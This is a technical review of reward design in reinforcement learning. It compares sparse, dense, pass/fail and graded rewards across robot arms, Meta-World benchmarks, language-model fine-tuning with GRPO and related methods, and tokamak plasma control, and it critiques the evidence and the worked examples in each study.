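A sparse reward can give too little guidance, and a dense one can commit the policy to a poor strategy too early, so a designer could use them in sequence. Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *From Sparse to Dense*, drawing on the way toddlers explore freely before they pursue particular goals. They compared four schedules: sparse reward throughout, dense reward throughout, and a switch in each direction. Their dense reward generally adds potential-based shaping, with a potential that rises as the agent gets closer to the goal.

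For several tasks, the researchers used soft actor-critic (SAC). Like DDPG, SAC uses the critic's gradient to update its policy, but the policy is stochastic and is rewarded for keeping its actions varied. In UR5-Reacher, a simulated arm with six joints must reach a randomly placed target. In CartPole-Reacher, the tip of a balanced pole must reach a target, and LunarLander requires a gentle landing. The researchers also used other algorithms to train agents to find objects in three-dimensional mazes from a first-person view. The table shows part of their results, from at least six runs per schedule. The three scores for the sparse-to-dense schedule are for three switching times, ordered from earliest to latest.

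| Task | Sparse only | Dense only | Sparse to dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| UR5-Reacher | 0 | 64 ± 13 | 66 ± 11, 66 ± 17, 94 ± 4 |
| CartPole-Reacher | 0.1 ± 0.3 | 3.9 ± 4.6 | 3.2 ± 4.0, 14.6 ± 11.0, 5.3 ± 7.5 |
| LunarLander | 143 ± 4 | 140 ± 15 | 139 ± 4, 63 ± 161, 169 ± 24 |
| Playroom maze | 17.5 | 18.9 | 23.0, 21.9, 25.8 |

Park and colleagues conclude that switching from sparse to dense reward works best. The best switching time beat both fixed rewards in every task, but this comparison favours switching because it uses the best of three noisy results. On UR5-Reacher, two of the three switching times did no better than dense reward throughout. The maze result is more convincing because all three switching times beat both fixed rewards. Switching from dense to sparse reward scored 0 on UR5-Reacher at every switching time, so the arm either had not learned the task before the switch or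 lost the skill afterwards.

It is unclear what the arm learned during the sparse phase, which covered the first 3,000 of 25,000 episodes in the most successful schedule. An arm trained with sparse reward throughout still scored 0 at the end, so the arm can hardly have learned from successes in the first 3,000 episodes. Park and colleagues attribute the phase's benefit to free exploration, which would fit SAC's bonus for varied behaviour. A run that began with 3,000 episodes of random actions would show whether the sparse reward contributed anything.

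The labels "sparse" and "dense" also cover different kinds of reward. LunarLander's sparse reward is the environment's default, which already rewards the lander for descending and for touching down gently. In one of the maze tasks, the dense reward adds 5 for coming within 100 units of the target object on a map 700 units wide, which makes it a step bonus with a wider radius. The general recipe is a true potential, but the published algorithm does not set the potential to zero when an episode ends, so the shaping may change which policy is best.

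Park and colleagues also argue that the switch from sparse to dense reward smooths the policy's loss surface. They plotted the loss, the quantity that training reduces, while shifting the policy's weights along two directions. The plots had shallower dips after this switch than after the other schedules. The researchers saw similar effects with PPO and with DQN, an algorithm for discrete actions, in a small grid world.

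Plots of SAC's policy loss are weaker evidence than those of Sullivan and colleagues, who ran every altered policy and measured its return. The loss depends on the critic's predictions for stored states, and changing the reward changes the critic, so the plots before and after a switch show two different functions. A smoother surface may mean only that the critic's predictions became smoother, not that small changes in the weights affect the robot less. Both kinds of plot also show only one or two of the thousands of directions in which training could move.

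The paper's sharpness measure estimates how much the policy loss can rise if the weights move by at most 0.02, which avoids judging the plots by eye. A low value indicates a wide, flat minimum, which some researchers associate with policies that cope better with new situations. In LunarLander, the best schedule had an average sharpness of 7.5, compared with 8.7 for dense reward and 9.0 for sparse reward, but these differences are within the variation between runs.

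In UR5-Reacher, the sparse-only runs had by far the lowest sharpness, 0.09, but never succeeded. Park and colleagues suggest that those networks had almost stopped receiving useful gradients. This is plausible, but it means that a flat surface can indicate either a robust policy or one that has learned nothing. Sharpness also depends on the scale of the reward, so comparing it across different rewards requires a correction. Multiplying every reward by ten makes the critic's values ten times larger and, if the bonus for randomness is small, does the same to the measured sharpness.

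### A constant penalty until the goal

Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, got much better results from a sparse reward. They trained SAC on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints that must bring its fingertip to a target in a plane. The task has an easy version with a large target and a hard version with a small one. They compared three ways of specifying it:

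- The guiding reward is minus the distance to the target, and 1 inside it. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps.
- The contact reward is 1 inside the target and 0 outside. Every episode also lasts 1,000 steps.
- The minimum-time reward is −1 at every step. The episode ends when the fingertip is inside the target and has almost stopped moving.

The minimum-time reward is constant, so the agent can learn only from how long each episode lasts. If an attempt runs out of time, the program moves the arm to a new starting position, keeps the same target and continues the count. It can also add a penalty for the time a reset takes.

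Vasan and colleagues trained 30 policies on each specification. Learning was fastest with the guiding reward, slower with the contact reward, and slowest with the minimum-time reward, where it also varied most between runs. But the final minimum-time policies reached the target about three times as fast as the others in the easy version and about twice as fast in the hard one. They also stayed inside the target more than 500 steps longer in test episodes of 5,000 steps.

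These policies had never trained on the guiding reward. In the easy version, they still scored as well on it as the policies that had, and in the hard version they scored better. A better policy for the guiding reward therefore existed, but SAC did not find it when it trained on that reward directly, so the slower arms were not due to the reward itself.

Besides making the reward sparse, the minimum-time specification changed the episode length and required the arm to stop at the target, which probably helped it stay there. The improvement should therefore not all be credited to sparsity. The guiding and contact policies often failed to stop at the target because their training did not require it.

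The guiding and contact rewards allow a cleaner comparison. Episodes have the same length under both, and both give a reward of 1 inside the target, so only the distance term differs. In this task, the arm learned faster with the smooth distance term. But when Vasan and colleagues scored the final policies on the contact reward, those trained without the distance term did about as well or slightly better.

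SAC learned good policies from the minimum-time reward, even though it follows the slope of its critic and the true value changes in jumps when the environment has no randomness. Its critic may have smoothed out the jumps, as DDPG's critic usually did in the task of Matheron and colleagues, and its policy also kept some noise.

The sparse reward works only if the agent reaches the goal by chance often enough. Vasan and colleagues ran an untrained policy for 20,000 steps and counted how many times it reached the goal. They repeated the test with various time limits on Reacher and on Ball-in-Cup, where the agent must swing a ball into a cup. Results after training were better in settings with more chance successes.

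A longer time limit gives the arm more time to find the target, but it does not always lead to more successes, because the arm can spend the extra time stuck in an unhelpful position. On a real Franka arm, limits of 3 and 6 seconds gave about 13 successes in 20,000 steps, while a limit of 30 seconds gave about 8. Vasan and colleagues therefore suggest tuning the time limit. Changing the limit does not alter the goal, because a reset doesn't end the episode in the minimum-time formulation.

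They set a threshold of ten chance successes in 20,000 steps. At that rate, the arm reaches the goal in one of every 2,000 stored time steps. SAC trains on random batches of 256 stored steps, so about one batch in eight contains a success. The threshold is a rule of thumb for this algorithm and batch size, and a method that discards its data after each update might need more successes.

Vasan and colleagues then used the rule on four real robots that learned from camera images: two arms, a wheeled base and a small toy robot. They chose time limits that gave between 11 and 19 chance successes, and the robots learned their tasks within about four and a half hours of operation, not counting resets. On the two arms, they also trained policies with a guiding reward based on how much of the target was visible and how central it was. The minimum-time policies were slightly faster and stayed on target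 longer, but the differences were smaller than in simulation.

Chance successes probably also explain much of the contrast with the result of Park and colleagues, whose simulated arm learned nothing from a sparse reward with the same algorithm. Their arm had to get within 0.02 units of a random point in three dimensions. Vasan and colleagues chose their time limits so that an untrained robot would sometimes succeed, and for one arm the target had to fill only 1.5 per cent of the camera image. Park and colleagues did not report how often their untrained arm succeeded, so this explanation is untested. If it is right, a designer can keep the step and make early successes common by starting with a wide tolerance and narrowing it as the policy improves. Vasan and colleagues showed this approach on both arms, but only in a single demonstration.

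### Two sets of rewards for the same tasks

Two sets of reward functions for a widely used benchmark allow a comparison across many more tasks. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) introduced 50 simulated tasks for a single robot arm, such as opening a drawer, pressing a button or putting an object in a given place. It later got new reward functions, but many papers did not state which set they used. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) restored both sets and retrained several algorithms on each.

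The first set of rewards started from a single reward for picking up an object and carrying it over a wall. This reward guided the arm through a fixed sequence: move above the object, lower the gripper, close it, lift, carry and lower again. The designers adapted it to other tasks mainly by removing steps. It depended both on the current state and on whether the arm had already closed the gripper. In the pick-and-place task, the reward ranged from slightly below zero to about 1,200 per time step.

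The second set has a mostly separate reward for each task, with values between 0 and 10. The designers express each condition, such as "the gripper is near the object", as a number that rises to 1 when the condition holds. They usually combine two of these numbers, a and b, with the formula ab/(a + b − ab), which equals 1 only when both conditions hold. If a and b are both 0.5, the result is one third. These rewards depend only on the current state and specify less about how to complete the task.

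The second set of rewards also contains jumps, as the formulas in a 2021 revision of Yu and colleagues' paper show. The reward for reaching a point has none, but the one for pick-and-place rises by at least 1 when the arm has grasped and lifted the object. That reward is at most 7 just before the object comes within 5 cm of the target, then jumps to 10. Comparing the two sets therefore does not test stepped rewards against smooth ones.

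McLean and colleagues used each algorithm to train a single policy on either ten or fifty tasks, with ten random seeds per algorithm. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts for three network designs built on SAC.

| Design | Ten tasks, first set | Ten tasks, second set | Fifty tasks, first set | Fifty tasks, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.4 | 84.9 | 60.6 | 65.8 |
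| PaCo | 26.2 | 73.6 | 18.6 | 58.4 |
| MOORE | 61.4 | 83.2 | 61.2 | 65.3 |

Every design did better with the second set, and PaCo's success rate roughly tripled. (Another table in the same paper lists 72.0 for MOORE on fifty tasks with the second set.) The choice of reward could also change which design seemed best. An earlier paper had reported 88.7 per cent for MOORE on ten tasks and 71.8 for Soft Modularization, but MOORE's figure came from the second set of rewards and Soft Modularization's from the first. When McLean and colleagues trained both designs on the second set, Soft Modularization was slightly ahead.

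They attribute most of the improvement to scale. When many tasks share one critic, a task with large rewards can dominate training. If one task's values are 100 times as large as another's, the same percentage error adds 10,000 times as much to the critic's squared loss. Training then does little to improve the critic's predictions for the task with small rewards. This problem would remain even if every reward were perfectly smooth.

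The critic's much lower loss with the second set is weaker evidence of better value predictions than they suggest, because the loss grows with the square of the reward. Making every reward 120 times smaller would lower the loss by a factor of 14,400 even if the percentage errors stayed the same. To show which critic was more accurate, the loss would need to be divided by the variance of the values, or normalized in a similar way.

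Their experiments with meta-learning, where an agent trains on some tasks so that it can adapt quickly to new ones, offer better evidence. They found no statistically significant difference between the two reward sets for MAML, a method that learns a good starting point for later training. Their version of MAML fits a new linear baseline to each batch of data, which keeps the advantages small whatever the size of the rewards. RL², a method whose policy receives past rewards as part of its input, did much worse with the first set, which made the raw rewards in that input very large. If the shape of the first set had been the main problem, MAML would probably have done worse with it too. However, MAML's success rates were modest with both sets, which leaves less room for a difference to appear.

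Reward scale also affected learning when the shape stayed the same. The second set's designers found that PPO learned significantly better when they multiplied rewards with a maximum of 1 by ten. Larger rewards can change how well a critic trains at a given learning rate and how much a fixed bonus for randomness counts relative to the task reward.

But scale cannot explain all of the improvement. McLean and colleagues report that in some tasks, optimising the first set's reward never produced a policy with a high success rate. Dividing the reward by a constant will not help if a policy can earn a high reward without completing the task. The first set's rewards also depend on earlier events, so the policy may not be able to tell from the current state which reward applies, and rescaling cannot fix this. Training on the first set with each task's rewards divided by a suitable constant would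 show how much of the improvement came from scale, but McLean and colleagues do not report doing this.

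## Experiments with language models: pass/fail against graded rewards

A pass/fail reward can limit how well a model learns in two ways. It gives a near-perfect answer the same reward as one that barely passes, so it discards information about quality. It might also make training erratic, with long stretches of identical rewards followed by a sudden success. One way to distinguish these effects is to measure how often the trained model's answers pass. Ignoring differences between passing answers should have little effect on this pass rate, while erratic training should lower it along with every other score.

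By this test, the experiments that keep the task fixed and change the shape of the final reward mostly show that pass/fail rewards lose information. The damage is greatest at levels stricter than the pass mark. One comparison, however, found almost no overall difference between pass/fail and graded rewards. Wei and colleagues make the most direct claim about stability. They added random noise to pass/fail rewards, but several of their results contradict their explanation of why the noise helps.

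### Forecasting transit delays

In *Do Math-Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?*, Fang, Zha and Di (2025) trained language models to predict how long a disruption on New York's subways and buses would last. The model reads a service alert, such as a notice that a signal problem is delaying trains, and writes a number of minutes. Half of the 21,092 disruptions in the data lasted 13 minutes or less, but the mean was 43 minutes and the longest lasted more than two days.

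If e is the size of the error in minutes and δ is a tolerance, the three rewards are:

- negative error: r = −e;
- pass/fail: r = 1 if e is below δ, and 0 otherwise;
- graded: r = 1 − (e/δ)^α if e is below δ, and 0 otherwise.

The exponent α sets the shape of the graded reward. With α = 1, the reward falls linearly with the error, so at a tolerance of 30 minutes, a 6-minute error earns 0.8 and a 24-minute error earns 0.2. As α grows, the curve approaches the pass/fail step.

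The main comparison used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, trained with DAPO on eight predictions per alert. The graded run used α = 1 and a tolerance of 30 minutes. Judging by the layout of the results, the pass/fail run used the same tolerance. The table shows accuracies calculated from the reported relative changes. It also includes the regression with the lowest mean error, a support vector regression on features of the alert text.

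| Method | Within 5 min | Within 10 min | Within 30 min | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded reward | 43.1% | 63.7% | 80.7% | 38.5 min |
| Negative error | 41.9% | 61.1% | 79.9% | 39.4 min |
| Pass/fail reward | 38.5% | 54.8% | 77.2% | 40.6 min |
| Regression | 34.9% | 56.3% | 81.3% | 30.9 min |

Compared with the graded reward, pass/fail lowered accuracy within 5 minutes by a relative 10.6 per cent and accuracy within 10 minutes by a relative 14.0 per cent. Negative error lowered them by only 2.9 and 4.1 per cent. Fang and colleagues give no error bars, but they found much the same pattern with GRPO, where pass/fail lowered the two accuracies by 13.2 and 14.8 per cent.

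Most of this loss is expected given the reward. A pass/fail reward with a 30-minute tolerance is the same for a 1-minute error as for a 29-minute error, so it doesn't train the model to make the closer prediction. A designer who cares about 5-minute errors could set the tolerance at 5 minutes, but the comparison doesn't include such a pass/fail run.

The width of the tolerance mattered about as much as the shape of the reward. In separate runs with Llama 3.1 8B, widening the graded reward's tolerance from 10 to 30 minutes reduced accuracy within 5 minutes by 11.3 per cent. The best run had α = 2 and got 47.1 per cent of predictions within 5 minutes. Lowering α makes the reward smoother and less like a step, but lowering it to 1 reduced accuracy by 3.7 per cent, and lowering it to 0.5 reduced accuracy by 7.4 per cent.

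The pass/fail run also scored 4.3 per cent lower on predictions within 30 minutes, which is what it was rewarded for. A likely explanation is that it learned more slowly. The graded reward favours predictions near the middle of the band, and these still pass when the model's next attempt is slightly different. The runs lasted only 100 updates of 64 alerts each, so a slower learner may not have had time to catch up. The pass/fail reward also ignores differences between passing answers, but that doesn't directly explain the lower score. Groups with identical rewards don't explain it either, because DAPO's dynamic sampling discards them.

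Fang and colleagues call the pass/fail reward unstable, partly because accuracy within 5 minutes fell late in several runs. But if the reward passes any answer within 30 minutes, a model's errors can grow from 3 minutes to 20 without losing any reward. A late fall in accuracy within 30 minutes would be better evidence of instability.

The gap between negative error and the graded reward is small because the two give identical advantages when α = 1 and every prediction in a group falls within the tolerance. In that case, one reward is a shifted and rescaled copy of the other, and group normalisation removes both the shift and the scale. The advantages differ when a prediction misses by more than the tolerance, for example when seven predictions are off by 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 minutes and the eighth is off by 500.

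| Error | Advantage, negative error | Advantage, pass/fail | Advantage, graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 min | 0.41 | 0.38 | 1.07 |
| 14 min | 0.34 | 0.38 | −0.40 |
| 500 min | −2.65 | −2.65 | −2.35 |

With negative error, the wild guess inflates the standard deviation so much that the good predictions end up with almost the same score. The graded reward limits the penalty for the wild guess, so the good predictions' scores stay further apart. But when every prediction misses by more than 30 minutes, the graded reward gives them all zero, while negative error still gives the nearest one the highest reward.

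None of the language models matched the regression's mean error, not even the one trained on negative error. Normalisation may be part of the reason. It gives predictions for a ten-hour closure the same weight as predictions for a ten-minute delay, although long disruptions contribute far more to the mean error.

### Cutting a continuous score at a threshold

In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of lost information, using an image network instead of a language model. The network draws a box around an object in a photograph. Its score is the area where the drawn box and the correct box overlap, divided by the total area the two cover. If the correct box is 100 pixels wide and the drawn box is the same size but 33 pixels to one side, the score is 0.5. At 14 pixels it is about 0.75, and at 5 pixels about 0.9.

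One version trained on the continuous score, and two trained on pass/fail rewards with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75. The table shows the approximate share of test images on which each version exceeded each of three levels.

| Training reward | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, cut at 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Pass/fail, cut at 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Continuous score | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.39 |

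Each pass/fail version did as well as the continuous one at its own threshold, so the step didn't prevent the network from learning to meet that threshold. The pass/fail versions did worse only above it, where passable and excellent boxes get the same reward. Sampling more boxes per image during training didn't close the gap.

The learning objective also changes with the reward. The pass/fail versions used MaxRL, which maximises the logarithm of the probability of success. The continuous version used TailRL, which averages the same logarithm over every possible threshold τ:

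J = ∫₀¹ log P(score > τ) dτ.

With a pass/fail reward, the probability of reaching a threshold is the same for every threshold, so TailRL becomes MaxRL. With a continuous score, the logarithm gives extra weight to high scores that the network rarely reaches. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much GRPO would lose from the same cuts.

TailRL and GRPO can reinforce different samples given the same scores. To estimate its gradient, TailRL divides the credit for each threshold equally among the samples that exceed it, then subtracts the group's average credit. For four boxes with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, the advantages are −0.18, −0.11, −0.01 and 0.29, so TailRL reinforces only the best box. GRPO's advantages are −1.26, −0.48, 0.29 and 1.45, so it also reinforces the box that scored 0.6.

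GRPO trained on the continuous score with 1,024 boxes per image located objects less accurately than TailRL did with 16. A graded reward supplies extra information, but the algorithm determines how much of it the policy learns.

A maze experiment had a similar result. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained a small text-generating network with partial credit for getting closer to the exit and for taking a shorter route. The weakest starting policy found a shortest path about once in 8,000 attempts, or roughly once every two updates at 4,096 attempts per update. Despite the partial credit, GRPO didn't learn reliably from the weakest starting policies, while TailRL did.

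### Partial credit for overlapping words

Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, compared pass/fail and graded rewards for a language model that can search for information and run Python code. The model had about 3 billion weights and trained with PPO and a critic. The pass/fail reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference exactly. The graded reward was the F1 score, which combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer:

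F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the reference is "Duke of York" and the model answers "York", precision is 1, recall is one third and the reward is 0.5.

Kumar and colleagues judged both versions by exact match on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. The average was 48.2 with the graded reward and 48.0 with pass/fail, but the graded reward did better on some benchmarks and worse on others. It raised the score from 40.4 to 41.6 on HotpotQA, whose factual questions require two pieces of information, and from 21.1 to 22.9 on the harder MuSiQue. Both gains are larger than the reported variation between runs.

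The graded reward lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on FinQA, which asks for calculations from financial tables. Word overlap is a poor measure of progress on such questions. For example, "3.2 million" and "3.7 million" share one of their two words, so the wrong figure would earn 0.5. The graded reward contained more information than a pass/fail reward, but some of that information was misleading on numerical questions.

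The critic may also have reduced the disadvantage of pass/fail rewards, because it gives the model graded feedback on intermediate steps. It predicts the final reward before and after each stage of the model's work, such as a search, and the change in its prediction becomes that stage's advantage. If a search raises the predicted chance of success from 0.4 to 0.7, its advantage is 0.3, even though the final reward can only be 0 or 1.

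How the training method distributed credit across stages mattered much more than the shape of the final reward. When Kumar and colleagues compared every stage with the final outcome instead of the critic's next prediction, the average fell from 48.0 to 40.9. Starting with an untrained critic reduced it to 39.8. The experiment gives no evidence that a pass/fail reward destabilised this system, but it is weak evidence about methods without a critic.

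### Adding random noise to pass/fail rewards

Wei and colleagues tried to fix the erratic gradients they had recorded in GRPO by adding a small random number to each reward. In their main experiments, they drew the number either uniformly from between −5 and 5 per cent of the maximum reward or from a normal distribution with the same spread. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for Qwen models with and without uniform noise.

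| Test | Before training | GRPO, 1,000 steps | With noise, 1,000 steps | GRPO, 9,000 steps | With noise, 9,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.9 | 85.7 | 89.2 | 89.1 | 90.8 |
| MATH | 39.0 | 47.9 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 52.0 |
| Geometry3K | 40.4 | 40.6 | 43.4 | 43.1 | 44.4 |

On all three tests, models trained for 1,000 steps with noise were at least as accurate as those trained for 9,000 steps without it. Noise also helped models from the Llama and Mistral families. The speed-up was smaller for Mistral-7B, which reached 58.3 per cent on GSM8K after 1,000 steps with uniform noise and 59.1 per cent after 9,000 steps without noise.

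With noise, the near-zero values and the spikes largely disappear from the gradient plots, which seems to support the explanation that noise stabilizes training. Wei and colleagues conclude that noise smooths the reward, supplies a gradient when every answer earns the same reward, and softens the jump when an answer first succeeds.

But the noise is independent of the answer, so it carries no information about the answer's quality. Suppose all four answers in a group are right, and noise changes their rewards from 1 to 1.03, 0.96, 1.01 and 0.98. After normalisation, the advantages are 1.30, −1.30, 0.56 and −0.56. The update discourages two correct answers, and another draw could just as easily have reversed every sign. The gradient no longer vanishes, but the added part averages to zero, so a larger gradient is not evidence of better guidance. In the box experiment, GRPO had the largest gradients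 and the lowest final accuracy.

Noise of this size can't reduce the large advantages of new successes by much either, so the steadier plots need some other explanation. Without noise, a lone right answer in a group of four has an advantage of 1.73. If the noisy rewards are 1.03, −0.04, 0.01 and −0.02, its advantage is still 1.73.

Several of the paper's own comparisons also count against the proposed mechanism:

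- **Noise level.** In a group with identical rewards, normalisation makes noise of 1 per cent as powerful as noise of 5 per cent. Yet after 1,000 steps on GSM8K, normal noise at the lower setting gave 86.0 per cent and at the higher one 89.0.
- **Direct remedies.** Dynamic sampling replaces groups with identical rewards, and gradient clipping limits sudden spikes. After 1,000 steps they reached 85.2 and 85.7 per cent, no better than plain GRPO. If either problem was slowing training, its remedy should have helped.
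- **A continuous reward.** Scores from a learned reward model rarely tie, but GRPO learned no faster from them, reaching 85.0 per cent after 1,000 steps. Adding noise to these scores made little difference. The scores measure human preference rather than correctness, so this comparison is less direct.
- **No division.** Noise also helped Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation and so doesn't magnify small random differences.

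The theoretical argument also has a gap. Wei and colleagues rely on a theorem that gives a minimum training time, which falls as the variance of the reward rises, but a lower minimum doesn't mean that training gets faster. In addition, the variance in the theorem comes from differences between answers, while the added noise would vary even if the model gave the same answer twice. Their proof that noise leaves the average gradient unchanged uses raw rewards, without GRPO's normalisation. They also acknowledge in their appendix that noise makes the ranking of answers less accurate.

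*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which Wei and colleagues cite, nevertheless found that random rewards can improve Qwen models. Clipping may be one reason. Suppose an advantage is +1 or −1 at random, and the program makes several updates on the same batch. If a token's probability falls more than 20 per cent below its old value, clipping blocks further pushes down but still allows pushes up. The reverse happens if it rises more than 20 per cent above. A token that started with a probability of 0.9 can't rise that far, so clipping can block only its downward pushes. Random rewards can then strengthen the model's existing habits, which helps if those habits are good. This can't happen with only one update per batch, and it is unclear whether it contributed to the gains from random rewards.

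Noise might also help by masking trivial differences in the GSM8K reward. That reward combines a term for correctness with several for formatting, one of which subtracts 0.001 for each extra character after the end of the answer. When all four answers are right, GRPO can turn these small differences in reward into full-sized advantages. However, this wouldn't explain gains on tests with simpler rewards.

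The reported accuracies also repeat unusually often. With uniform noise, accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions is 89.31 per cent at 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 steps, then 89.99 per cent at 6,000, 7,000 and 8,000. A model that is still changing would rarely get the same number of questions right at three checkpoints in a row. If these are the best scores up to each step rather than the scores at that step, they make the noisy runs look better than they should in comparison with GRPO on MATH, where the scores rise and fall.

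A more informative experiment would repeat each run with several random seeds and compare two versions, one that adds noise only to groups with identical rewards and one that adds it only to groups with both passes and failures. If the first version reproduced the speed-up, random updates would be responsible. If only the second did, the cause would have to be how noise changes the comparison between right and wrong answers.

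## Reward terms in working systems: tolerance bands and length penalties

Many designers of working systems give the full reward inside a band of acceptable values and reduce it gradually outside. This keeps the definition of success sharp while still rewarding a near miss more than a distant one. Few designers use a step or a slope alone. Their systems show that a particular combination of reward, algorithm and simulator can work, but they are weaker evidence about the shape of the reward, because most builders train with only one shape. Plasma control and length limits for language models are exceptions, since researchers in both areas trained the same system with different rewards.

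### The tolerance function

Google DeepMind's control simulation software includes a function called tolerance for building rewards with a tolerance band. ManiSkill, another robot simulator, adapts it in *Source code for mani_skill.envs.utils.rewards.common*. The designer sets the band's lower and upper bounds, a margin, the reward at the margin and the type of curve. The reward is 1 inside the band. Outside, it falls along the curve to the chosen value, 0.1 by default, at one margin from the nearest bound. If the margin is zero, the function is a step bonus.

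The Gaussian curve is

reward = v^((e/m)²),

where e is the distance outside the band, m is the margin and v is the value at the margin. With v = 0.1, the reward is 0.56 at half a margin, 0.1 at one margin and 0.0001 at two.

For the robot arm, the band runs from 0 to 5 cm from the target.

| Distance to target | Step (margin 0) | Gaussian, margin 5 cm | Gaussian, margin 25 cm | Linear, margin 25 cm |
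|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cm | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 cm | 0 | 0.91 | 0.996 | 0.96 |
| 10 cm | 0 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 15 cm | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 30 cm | 0 | 10⁻²⁵ | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 35 cm | 0 | 10⁻³⁶ | 0.04 | 0 |

A robot-arm reaching task in research code hosted on Hugging Face uses the target's radius as both the tolerance band and the margin. This corresponds to the 5 cm margin in the table. For an arm that starts 30 cm away, the reward is almost as flat as the step bonus.

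The wide Gaussian has the opposite weakness, because its slope is zero at the edge of the band. An arm that stops at 6 cm loses only 0.4 per cent of the reward, compared with 4 per cent under the linear curve. Both curves suit a task where the hand should stay on the target. If reaching the band ended the episode, they would encourage the arm to hover just outside it and keep collecting reward.

The curves also differ in their support, the range of distances over which the reward is above zero. The linear curve reaches zero 1.11 margins outside the band, so it gives no guidance to an arm at 35 cm, while the Gaussian with the same margin still gives a reward of 0.04. The Gaussian has infinite support in theory, but computers round very small numbers to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, the Gaussian with a 5 cm margin becomes exactly zero about 39 cm from the target. Finite support can help when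 a scene has several targets, because distant ones contribute nothing to the reward.

The wrong curve can bring the jump back. At its default setting, ManiSkill's hyperbolic option computes the reward outside the band as 1/(1 + exp(2.99e/m)), where e is the distance from the band and m is the margin. As the hand leaves the band, the reward drops from 1 to 0.5, so half of the original step remains. One margin out, the reward is about 0.05 instead of the 0.1 that the designer requested. Plotting the reward before training would reveal the problem.

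### Averages and products

Most tasks have more than one condition. If the arm must also keep a glass upright, the designer has to combine a closeness term a and an uprightness term b, each between 0 and 1, into one reward.

Averaging two reward terms, (a + b)/2, lets the policy make up for a low score on one with a high score on the other. A robot arm that reaches the target but drops the glass earns 0.5, the same as an arm that does both jobs half well. The product, ab, is zero if either term is zero, so the policy must meet both conditions at least partly to earn any reward. A policy that scores 1 and 0.3 has a higher average than one that scores 0.6 on both terms (0.65 against 0.6), but a lower product (0.3 against 0.36).

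The product ab makes early progress harder to detect, because its slope with respect to a is b. While the glass is badly tilted, b is small, so moving the hand closer adds almost no reward. If both terms are 0.1, raising a to 0.2 adds 0.05 to the average but only 0.01 to the product. Products also shrink quickly as terms are added. Ten terms of 0.8 multiply to 0.11, even though every condition is close to being met.

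A designer can soften the product by giving a less important term a floor. For example, multiplying by (1 + b)/2 instead of b halves the reward when the glass falls rather than removing it. The arm can then earn reward for approaching the target before it has learned to hold the glass.

### Plasma control with "good" and "bad" distances

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a hot plasma in place for fusion research. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy for TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland. The policy reads 92 sensor measurements and sets the voltages of 19 coil circuits 10,000 times a second. Training takes place in a simulator and only training uses the reward, so the reward can depend on quantities that the real machine cannot measure directly, such as the exact outline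 of the plasma.

Each reward term converts an error into a number between 0 and 1 using two distances. The term is 1 at the "good" distance or closer, and 0.1 at the "bad" distance. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), who used the same kind of term for DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, give a formula that simplifies to

term = 2/(1 + 19^x), with a maximum of 1, where x = (error − good)/(bad − good).

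This is one half of a sigmoid. Unlike the Gaussian, it is steepest at the good distance, so small improvements keep increasing the reward until the term saturates.

Tracey and colleagues compared a loose setting, with good and bad at 0.005 and 0.05, and a tight one at 0 and 0.025. The units are presumably metres, which gives these values:

| Error | Loose: good 0.5 cm, bad 5 cm | Tight: good 0 cm, bad 2.5 cm |
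|---|---|---|
| 0.2 cm | 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 cm | 1 | 0.71 |
| 1 cm | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 2.5 cm | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 5 cm | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 10 cm | 0.004 | 0.00002 |

The table illustrates the trade-off they describe. A loose bad distance makes the reward easier to find, but precise control is harder to learn because the last improvements hardly change the reward. Halving an error of 5 cm adds 0.33 to the loose term and 0.09 to the tight one. Halving an error of 1 cm adds 0.16 to the loose term and 0.24 to the tight one. The best policy may in principle be much the same under both settings, but training has to find it by following noisy gradients.

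### A smooth maximum that acts like a minimum

A plasma controller has to get several things right at once, including the plasma's shape, its electric current and the position of any X-points. An X-point is a place where the magnetic field that shapes the plasma cancels out, which gives the plasma's edge a corner. Tracey and colleagues combine the terms with a function called the smooth maximum:

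combined reward = Σ wᵢxᵢe^(αxᵢ) / Σ wᵢe^(αxᵢ),

where xᵢ is a term, wᵢ is its importance and α is a setting. With α = 0, this is a weighted average. With a strongly negative α, the lowest terms get most of the weight, so despite its name the function approaches the minimum.

| Two equally important terms | Average | Product | Smooth maximum, α = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
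| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.114 |
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.221 |
| 1.0 and 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.110 |

With α = −5, raising the worse term from 0.1 to 0.2 nearly doubles the smooth maximum, but raising the better term from 0.9 to 1.0 lowers it slightly, from 0.114 to 0.110. The combined reward falls because its derivative with respect to a term is negative whenever that term exceeds the combined reward by more than 1/|α|, which is 0.2 here.

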